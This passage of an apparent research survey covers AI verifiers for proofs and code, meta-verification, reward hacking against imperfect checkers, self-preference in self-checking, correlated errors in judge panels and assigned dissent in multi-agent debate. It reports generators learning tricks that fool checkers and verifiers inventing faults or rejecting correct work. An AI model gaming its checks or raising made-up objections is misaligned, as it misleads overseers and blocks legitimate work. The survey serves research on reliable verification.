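R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta

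R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and R_meta is the grade for the generator's self-assessment. The table shows the most a correctly formatted response can earn.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
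| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof gets more reward for saying so than for claiming to have one, but gets the most reward for fixing the faults it finds.

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. For the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
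2. The meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a fault, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that it received, that score becomes its label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or out of the data.

A flawed proof gets the label "correct" if every analysis misses the flaw, and the next verifier learns to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

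With a large search, the finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to expert graders. No experiment separates the contribution of meta-verification from that of the search or the underlying model. The reward for self-assessment may not be essential. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward for the proof writer but set the weight on self-assessment to zero, and their system still won a gold medal at the 2026 IMO with 30 points out of 42.

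Their system also shows that different models can make the same grading mistakes. Its verifiers gave the six submitted proofs a total of about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both gave too much credit to two proofs that the official graders awarded one point each.

Training can also make a verifier stricter without making it better overall. Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned a general model on about 415,000 examples, more than half of them proof reviews. They tested it on 300 proofs, accepting a proof only if all eight of its reviews gave full marks. The fine-tuned model accepted 4.5% of the wrong proofs, down from 31.6% for the general model, but it rejected 69.1% of the correct ones, up from 22.8%. A jury of models decided which proofs were correct, so its errors also affect these rates.

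### Scoring verifiers on the faults they name

Checking a verifier's reasons is also a stricter way to evaluate it. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts marked the first fatal error in each and any minor errors before it. A grading model then compared each verifier's review with the experts' notes and gave it a score:

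- 1 for the right verdict, with every relevant fault named and no significant invented ones
- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing minor ones or adding a few false complaints
- 0.5 for rejecting a faulty proof mostly for the wrong reasons
- 0 for the wrong verdict.

| Verifier | Correct proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected | Average score on faulty proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 73.3% | 0.55 |
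| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 0.35 |

If the models had named the right faults in every rejection, the last two columns would match. GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.75 per faulty proof it rejected. A rejection for the wrong reasons still earns 0.5, so up to half of those rejections could have been for the wrong reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected about half as many faulty proofs but averaged about 0.92 on them, so it missed more errors but was usually right about the ones it reported. Newer models have since replaced both.

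GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, and Kong and colleagues judged 94 of those rejections too strict. The model treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or choices of notation as serious errors. Reviewers of hardware designs similarly invented requirements.

Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a verifier, using the same four scores as its reward. The table shows its verdicts on 94 proofs kept out of training. Each row after the third adds to the one before.

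| Training | Correct proofs rejected | Faulty proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| More difficult proofs marked by experts | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| Corrected versions of faulty proofs | 18.6% | 23.0% |

Rewarding the reasons reduced false acceptance by about five points compared with rewarding only the verdict, which is a difference of a few proofs on a test this small. The table covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons improved.

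Adding corrected proofs to the training data made a much larger difference. Most of the difficult proofs that the experts had marked were faulty, and training on more of them made the verifier reject more proofs, both correct and faulty. Kong and colleagues then had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' suggestions. This added about 1,200 correct examples and cut false rejection by more than half, which fits Bottman and Oblomkov's result with buggy programs. The verifier can also consult a reference solution, but unsolved problems don't have one.

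### Newer critics for code and agents

For code, tests can supply the verdicts, and some developers reward a verifier only for matching them. *SWE-Critix* (2026) gives its verifier +1 when its judgement of a coding agent's run matches the test results and −1 when it doesn't. If the run failed its tests, a verifier that invents a fault can still earn full reward, as it could under DeepSeek's original formula. Tests can also be wrong, as they were when they passed the faulty Django patches, and the verifier is then trained to agree with them.

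Other training methods tie the reward more closely to the fault:

- *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses a label for every step of an agent's run, so the verifier has to find where the run went wrong. It can still give a wrong explanation for the right step.
- *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to images, with a separate model judging whether the verifier's stated reason for a rejection is real.
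- *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to state a fault as a test that a computer can run. The reward favours tests that distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

Runnable tests, where possible, are probably the best protection against invented faults. A test for a made-up requirement will tend to fail correct patches as well as incorrect ones, so it gets little reward in training, and no model has to judge whether the objection sounds convincing. Many faults in proofs and plans can't be tested this way.

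Training also seems to make critics more useful to the agents they advise. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small trained critics raised the success rates of six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. They beat untrained critics with every agent, so adding a second model doesn't explain the whole gain. In each case, the paper reports results from the better of two starting points for the critic, so the reported gains are probably somewhat larger than a user would see.

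Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's newer code reviewer to make fewer false complaints than CriticGPT. It now comments on real software changes, and developers altered their code after 52.7% of its comments. This percentage doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, because developers can ignore correct comments and act on wrong ones. OpenAI doesn't use this reviewer unchanged to train its code generator. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator that learns to satisfy a reviewer too well may produce overcautious or stylised code.

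### Training a generator against an imperfect verifier

When a verifier supplies the reward, the generator learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can learn to cause the error.

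Random errors are the milder case. If r is the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate, a correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a. The difference is

J = 1 − r − a

In theory, the generator learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the theory is a rough guide. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same J.

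The formula gives a J of 0.46 for Moshkov and colleagues' lenient general proof verifier and 0.26 for their strict fine-tuned one. The strict model is safer for deciding when to stop searching for a proof, but the lenient one would provide a clearer training signal if its errors were random. Its errors probably aren't random, because a proof writer could learn which kinds of gap it overlooks.

Checker errors that a generator can learn to cause are far more damaging. In one controlled experiment, a checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The generator learned to use the word, and its true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with an accurate checker. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the generator didn't adopt it.

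*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the same problem in explanations. A model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, while an exact checker recorded the true quality of each explanation. One training reward gave credit for relevant features but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite more features, and its score under that reward reached 0.974 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. A critic that is rewarded for each real fault it names, but not penalized for false ones, has the same incentive to pad its list.

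A better verifier reduces the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the generator worse, while those right at least 92% of the time improved it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to answer medical and science questions while a verifier checked their answers against a list of criteria. With a stronger verifier, a panel of other models still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the verifier newly credited as met, but that share didn't grow during training. With a weaker verifier, it rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions.

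A verifier's accuracy before training is an incomplete guide to how well it will work during training, because the generator's outputs change as it learns. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, which suggests that a fixed verifier will miss more errors as training goes on. Few studies have measured this during training.

The known remedies only partly work. In one study, researchers retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses those tricks had caused. A new search then found tricks that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time. In another study, switching to a trusted checker on every second training step prevented a collapse, but the generator kept using the trick. Almost all of this evidence comes from one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used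 a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward.

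## Choosing the checker and combining several

Calling the same model again is the simplest way to check its work, but the model still has the gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning that produced the errors. A developer may do better with a different model, or with several.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared these choices using 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They scored each pairing of generator and verifier by its verifier gain:

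verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The gain is the improvement from retrying without limit until the verifier accepts an answer. Like the retry formula for plans, it assumes every problem is equally hard, but it predicted the actual improvement well when Lu and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts.

Verifiers with the same accuracy can have very different gains. Suppose that half of a generator's answers are correct:

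| Verifier | False rejection | False acceptance | Accuracy | Accepted answers that are correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 60% | 67.5% | 61% | 11 points |
| Strict | 50% | 15% | 67.5% | 77% | 27 points |

The strict verifier adds more than twice as much as the lenient one, but it needs about three attempts for each accepted answer rather than 1.3. The gain doesn't account for these extra attempts.

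### Self-verification and other model families

The models answered questions from nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge. They then judged their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger within a family, and largest across families.

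Models that were better at solving problems gained less from checking their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models do much of their checking before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses an error during these checks, it will probably miss it again. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

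The strength of the generators may explain part of the difference. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any verifier. A strong model that checks other families is mostly checking weaker models, which have more room to improve and make errors that are easier to catch. Lu and colleagues averaged the gains over all the generators in each group, so a strong model would appear to help other families more than its own even if it had no bias towards its own answers.

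In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models each judged wrong answers from all six to questions about medical images. Each judgement took place in a fresh session that hid which model had written the answer. The analysis controlled for some verifiers being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing. Every model still favoured its own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those ratios, a model that accepts another model's wrong answer 50% of the time would accept a comparable one of its own about 70% to 90% of the time. The study didn't test frontier models or tasks such as code review, where the effect may be smaller.

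### Confidence in one's own answers

In an ordinary chat, the model's answers are labeled as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested the effect of this label by showing six open models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of a user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked for it. GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 8 to 22 points. A tendency to flatter the user would have made the models more confident in the user's answers instead.

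Presenting the answer as a user's lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26. However, the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so almost any uniform drop in confidence would have improved the ECE. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as a user's.

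The pattern was broadly similar for correct and incorrect answers, though models rated some wrong answers as high as 60% when they were labelled as the model's own and close to 0% when they were labelled as a user's. Relabelling needs no extra resources and is worth trying, but a team should check whether it also improves AUROC.

Hiding who wrote an answer can't help a model correct a mistake it would make again. When Jin and colleagues had models re-solve questions without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the models made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases.

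### What makes a second check useful

Self-verification can still work if the second call has something the first lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four possibilities: several attempts that disagree, a narrower task, new evidence from a source or calculation, and a record of past failures. The planning critic that wrote out the state after every action, for example, had a narrower task.

Jin and colleagues used disagreement to design a more focused check:

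1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
2. If the answers differ, the model writes a neutral question about what in the image would distinguish them.
3. A fresh call examines the image and answers that question without seeing either answer.
4. Another call decides which answer the observation supports. The first answer stands only if the observation supports it.

This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged the question independently of the proposed answer. An earlier version of the check overturned 23.9% of wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of rightly accepted ones. It overturned more wrong answers than right ones because more than half of the accepted answers were wrong. At those rates, it would have done the reverse if fewer than about a third had been wrong.

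A different model can also notice different faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, scored no higher than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

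The comparison is poorly documented. The same-model reviews have no raw output, and Song excluded one run of doubtful origin. Still, both this experiment and the one on verifier gain support using a checker from another model family, as long as it is also a capable reviewer.

### Rules for combining verdicts

A developer who uses several reviewers needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Suppose n reviewers err independently, each with false rejection rate r and false acceptance rate a.

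| Rule | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if any reviewer objects | 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ | aⁿ |
| Reject if most reviewers object (n = 3) | 3r² − 2r³ | 3a² − 2a³ |
| Reject only if all reviewers object | rⁿ | 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ |

If any objection is enough to reject, faulty work gets through only when all n reviewers accept it, which has probability aⁿ. Correct work survives only when nobody objects, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Requiring every reviewer to object reverses the two calculations. A majority of three makes a false rejection when exactly two reviewers err, with probability 3r²(1 − r), or when all three do, with probability r³. These add up to 3r² − 2r³. For any odd number of reviewers,

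majority false rejection = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) × rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from n. Replacing r with a gives the false acceptance rate.

For example, three reviewers might each reject 10% of correct patches and accept 30% of faulty ones. The last two columns assume 100 patches, 20 of them faulty.

| Rule | False rejection | False acceptance | Correct patches rejected | Faulty patches accepted |
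|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10.0% | 30.0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Any of three objects | 27.1% | 2.7% | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Majority objects | 2.8% | 21.6% | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| All three object | 0.1% | 65.7% | 0.1 | 13.1 |

The majority rule accepts fewer faulty patches than a single reviewer and rejects fewer correct ones. Rejecting a patch when any reviewer objects, instead of when a majority does, stops about 4 more faulty patches but rejects about 19 more correct ones. This stricter rule is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty patch does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

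The best rule also depends on which way the reviewers tend to err. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With lenient reviewers like this, it makes sense to act on any objection. They also cite AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Three independent reviewers with those rates would do better if an answer were rejected only when all three objected. Together they would reject about 6% of correct answers and accept about 6% of wrong ones.

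### Pessimistic verification of proofs

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) rejected a mathematical proof if any review found an error. They argue that errors in proofs are hard to find, so one review that identifies an error should count for more than several that miss it. A majority vote would discard that one review. In their tests, majority voting barely improved as they added reviews, while the pessimistic rule improved steadily.

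They tried three ways of dividing the work:

- The simple version reviews the whole proof several times.
- The vertical version splits the proof into short passages and reviews each one closely.
- The progressive version reviews the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and so on. It stops after any round that finds a flaw.

The progressive version gave the best results for its cost. On 1,000 competition proofs graded by people, up to seven checks by GPT-5-mini reduced false acceptance from about 34% for a single review (calculated from the reported scores) to 18.4%. False rejection rose from 8.3% to 15.0%.

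Pessimistic verification also helped a generator revise its proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points without a verifier, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive version used about 25% fewer tokens than the twelve whole-proof checks, but about eight times as many as Gemini alone. With only six problems, the difference between 17 and 22 points could easily be due to chance.

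Many of the apparent false rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues examined 70 proofs that the human graders had marked correct but the progressive method had rejected:

| Verifier | Cases examined | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

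Huang and colleagues conclude that most rejections by the three stronger models were based on critical errors that the graders had missed. The majority was narrow, at 27 of 50, and for GPT-5 the count was 9 of 20, less than half. Whether a minor error justifies rejection depends on the grading standard. The researchers also judged the cases themselves, and independent graders might have disagreed with some of their decisions.

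The finding still fits Farrag's discovery of bugs in programs labelled correct. But better labels would also lower the false rejection rate of a single review, so the extra checks may still increase false rejections. Qwen's results show that this rule is dangerous with a weak reviewer, because almost all of the objections examined were invented and each further check could produce another.

### When reviewers share errors

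The formulas above assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which can be far from true. In a proof long enough for seven checks, three cover each line: one of the whole proof, one of a half and one of a quarter. If each independently missed 34% of flaws, only about 4% of flawed proofs would pass all three. In the proof results, 18.4% of flawed proofs passed. Shorter proofs received fewer checks, which may account for some of the gap, but shared blind spots are a likely reason for much of it.

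For two reviewers with the same false acceptance rate a, the chance that both accept a faulty item is

a² + φa(1 − a)

where φ is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With a = 30%, both accept 9% of faulty work when φ is 0, 18% when it is 0.44 and 30% when it is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer.

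To express correlation as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a standard formula from survey sampling. The average of k independent votes has variance σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one vote. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance is σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance of an average of n_eff independent votes, gives

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

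Nine judges equal exactly two independent votes when 1 + 8φ = 4.5, which makes φ 3.5/8, or about 0.44. Kohli measured an average φ of 0.391 on the sentence pairs, which gives 2.18 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, φ was 0.440, which gives 1.99. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so with a correlation of 0.44, even an unlimited number of judges would give only about 2.3 effective votes.

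To see how this affects the combination rules, suppose the three reviewers in the earlier example share a single verdict on 44% of patches and judge the rest independently, with the same individual error rates as before. The errors of any two reviewers then have a correlation of 0.44.

| Rule | False rejection, independent → correlated | False acceptance, independent → correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three objects | 27.1% → 19.6% | 2.7% → 14.7% |
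| Majority objects | 2.8% → 6.0% | 21.6% → 25.3% |
| All three object | 0.1% → 4.5% | 65.7% → 50.0% |

Other patterns of shared error with the same correlation would give somewhat different figures. In this pattern, accepting a patch only if no reviewer objects lets through more than five times as many faulty patches as the formula for independent errors predicts. But correlation also reduces false rejections under that rule, because the reviewers' mistaken objections tend to fall on the same patches.

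### Limits of larger and more varied panels

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On the other three sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A developer would need labelled examples to know which judge was best.

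When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking the judges for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between them from 0.391 to 0.456. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or using a standard method to estimate each judge's reliability, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini (0.60). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had found similar results across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly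 correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A checker from a different family may therefore be better than self-verification but still provide much less than an independent second opinion.

Some of this correlation may reflect hard questions. In the working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) adjusted for each question's difficulty and found that a measure of agreement between models fell from 0.498 to about zero. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's lost accuracy on the main test.

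The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Zinner used a statistical model that estimates difficulty from the AI models' performance, so a question that most of them get wrong counts as hard even if people find it easy. In either case, a panel whose members tend to fail on the same questions will make more joint errors than formulas that assume independence predict.

AI reviews of scientific papers show the same problem in a less artificial task. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Each model agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person did, but the eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. They missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses people had raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times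 as correlated as people's. None of six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conformity, both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

The study also gave the reviews to nine AI adjudicators. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a paper that a conference had rejected. All nine adjudicators accepted it after reading the AI reviews, but most rejected it after reading the human reviews. Across the experiment, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and 5.8% when they read human reviews.

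A conference can reject a good paper, so these cases aren't necessarily errors. The conference also based its decisions on the human reviews, so adjudicators who read those reviews had an advantage in predicting the outcome. The study is better evidence that the AI reviewers left out the same things than that the adjudicators made bad decisions.

A team that wants to combine reviewers can measure how much their errors overlap by running them all on the same labelled examples and counting how often they fail together. In Kohli's data, about 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate of the number of effective votes. The team should count shared false acceptances and shared false rejections separately, because the effect of each depends on the rule used to combine verdicts. If an added reviewer catches few faults that the others miss, the money may be better spent on tests or other new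 evidence.

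## Assigned dissent in discussions between models

Reviewers can also discuss a question before they decide. A reviewer who has noticed a fault may then convince the others, but a wrong majority may also persuade that reviewer to drop the objection. Some developers therefore assign one model to disagree, as a devil's advocate.

### How a group includes a dissenter

The simplest design has two opposing speakers and a judge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 2024 system by Liang and colleagues, in which the judge steers the exchange towards a final answer. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, used a version of it to decide whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or has no relation to it:

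1. A manager model estimates the probability of each label.
2. The program assigns the two likeliest labels at random to a proponent and an opponent, so either may have to defend a label it wouldn't have chosen.
3. The two debaters speak twice each.
4. A stronger model reads the transcript and decides. If neither side has grounded its case in the text, it answers "no relation".

Some designs require the dissenter to object. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), a skeptic reads an essay and another agent's praise for it, and may only criticise. The skeptic in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) can end up agreeing. It sees the other agents' answers, reasoning and confidence from the previous round, then states whether it will keep or change its own answer.

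The decision rule determines how much influence a lone dissenter has. Under majority voting the other models can outvote it, while a unanimity rule gives it a veto. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks and consensus rules improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

The idea comes from research on human groups, where the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of Nemeth's experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other members' arguments were preprogrammed. Some participants faced a member who sincerely favoured a higher award, and others faced one whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.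 The two dissenters made the same arguments, so only their apparent sincerity differed.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to strengthen their original view. In the new experiment, some participants knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned position, some knew that the advocate didn't, and some knew nothing about the advocate's real view. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did in any of these conditions. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

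Assigned dissent still has some value. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with dialectic inquiry, another formal method of introducing conflict, in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

Nemeth's finding may not carry over to language models, because a developer can hide the assignment from the other agents, which then have no reason to discount the objection as an act. But the dissenter may still argue badly for a position that the evidence doesn't support. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in the role often do this.

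### A model of withheld dissent

A group may not need an assigned dissenter if its members voice the disagreements they already have. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of when this is enough to overturn a wrong majority. It has four behaviours:

- **Withholding.** When the visible majority disagrees with an agent's private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c.
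- **Internalisation.** An agent that withholds its answer adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a.
- **Reconsideration.** An agent that states its own answer reconsiders it with probability ρ × d, where d is the share of visible answers that disagree.
- **Correction.** An agent that reconsiders ends up with the correct answer with probability r.

Suppose that almost everyone in a large group is wrong and only 100 agents are right, with a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8. At a withholding rate of 0.3, 70 of the 100 state the correct answer in a typical round. They persuade 56 of the wrong agents (70 × 0.8), but 14 of the 70 switch to the majority's answer (70 × 0.2). The other 30 stay quiet, and 15 of them adopt the wrong answer (30 × 0.5). The correct minority therefore grows by 27 (56 − 14 − 15).

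At a withholding rate of 0.8, only 20 speak up. They add a net 12 to the minority, but 40 of the 80 who stay quiet adopt the wrong answer, so the minority shrinks by 28.

The net gain for each agent that speaks up is γ = ρ(2r − 1), which is 0.6 here. The minority neither grows nor shrinks when the gain from speaking equals the loss from silence, (1 − c)γ = ca. Solving for c gives the critical rate:

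c* = γ / (γ + a) = 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55

A correct minority can overturn a wrong consensus only below c*. If agents internalised the majority's answer only 20% of the time, c* would rise to 0.75.

### Telling agents not to withhold dissent

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on simulated hiring panels of five agents, using nine language models. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, but the agents' private notes, taken together, favoured the stronger one. In each of three rounds, every agent announced a recommendation and could reveal one note. In a separate call, each agent gave a private answer that the others would not see.

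One instruction was to answer honestly even if it meant contradicting everyone, because a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. Agents given this instruction withheld less, and their panels gained more from discussion. An instruction to value cohesion had the opposite effect.

Models that reason before they answer withheld less than the others, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that they stayed above their critical rate under every instruction. They also tended to reveal the notes that supported their own choice. Switching reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, made discussion more helpful in all six models tested this way.

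In a further test, the researchers replaced each agent's public answer with the visible majority's answer, and the gain from discussion nearly vanished. Substituting the agent's private answer instead raised the gain only for GPT-4o mini, because the other three models were already stating their private answers.

The measured withholding rate includes more than withholding, because it counts every agent that privately held another answer and then moved to the majority's, even if new evidence persuaded it. The comparison also used unequal amounts of computation, since the panels gave 5 answers for the initial vote and another 15 during the discussion. Extra votes would be a poor substitute for discussion here, though, because asking an agent again can't give it another agent's notes.

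### The Catfish agent

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, built a devil's advocate for groups of models that answer medical questions. They named it the Catfish agent, after the story that a catfish keeps the sardines in a tank moving. Two earlier medical systems had settled on an answer without real discussion on at least 61% of hard questions.

A moderator model first sorts each question by difficulty:

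- On a basic question, the moderator makes a diagnosis and the Catfish agent looks for gaps in its reasoning.
- On an intermediate question, several expert agents make independent diagnoses and then discuss them. The Catfish agent has an assigned specialty, watches the discussion and challenges weak reasoning.
- On an advanced question, several teams work in turn. The Catfish agent chooses its own specialty and can intervene in any team, whose members must respond.

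The objections range from gentle questions to direct challenges, and get stronger when the experts agree quickly and uncritically. The Catfish agent can also decline to intervene. The moderator makes the final decision.

For example, the moderator chose a CT scan for a pregnant woman with a suspected blood clot in the lung. The Catfish agent objected that the radiation could harm the fetus and proposed a different scan, and the moderator switched to the correct answer. In another case, the moderator ignored a useful challenge and got the question wrong.

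The team tested parts of the design on hard questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with GPT-4o in every role:

| Version | Correct answers | Intermediate questions with no discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish agent | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Catfish agent advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Catfish agent joins the experts only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
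| Full design | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The whole-number scores suggest a test of about 100 questions. On a test that small, the 14-point gain from the full design is only slightly larger than what chance could easily produce, and the 5 points from adjusting the tone could well be noise. The table also doesn't separate wrong answers the Catfish agent corrected from right answers it made wrong.

Across nine sets of hard questions, the full Catfish system with GPT-4o averaged 33%, compared with 25% for a vote over several GPT-4o answers. On the MedQA questions, it scored 50%, close to the 48% scored by an automatically designed workflow. Wang and colleagues didn't give the systems equal numbers of model calls. A vote with as many calls as the full Catfish system would show whether the objections or the extra calls produced the gain.

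### Advocates that abandon their role

Assigned dissent also requires the dissenter to stay in its role. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, tested this in a system where advocate models assess political statements from critical, balanced and charitable viewpoints. The advocates received a fact-check of each statement, and another model judged which viewpoint their written assessments actually took.

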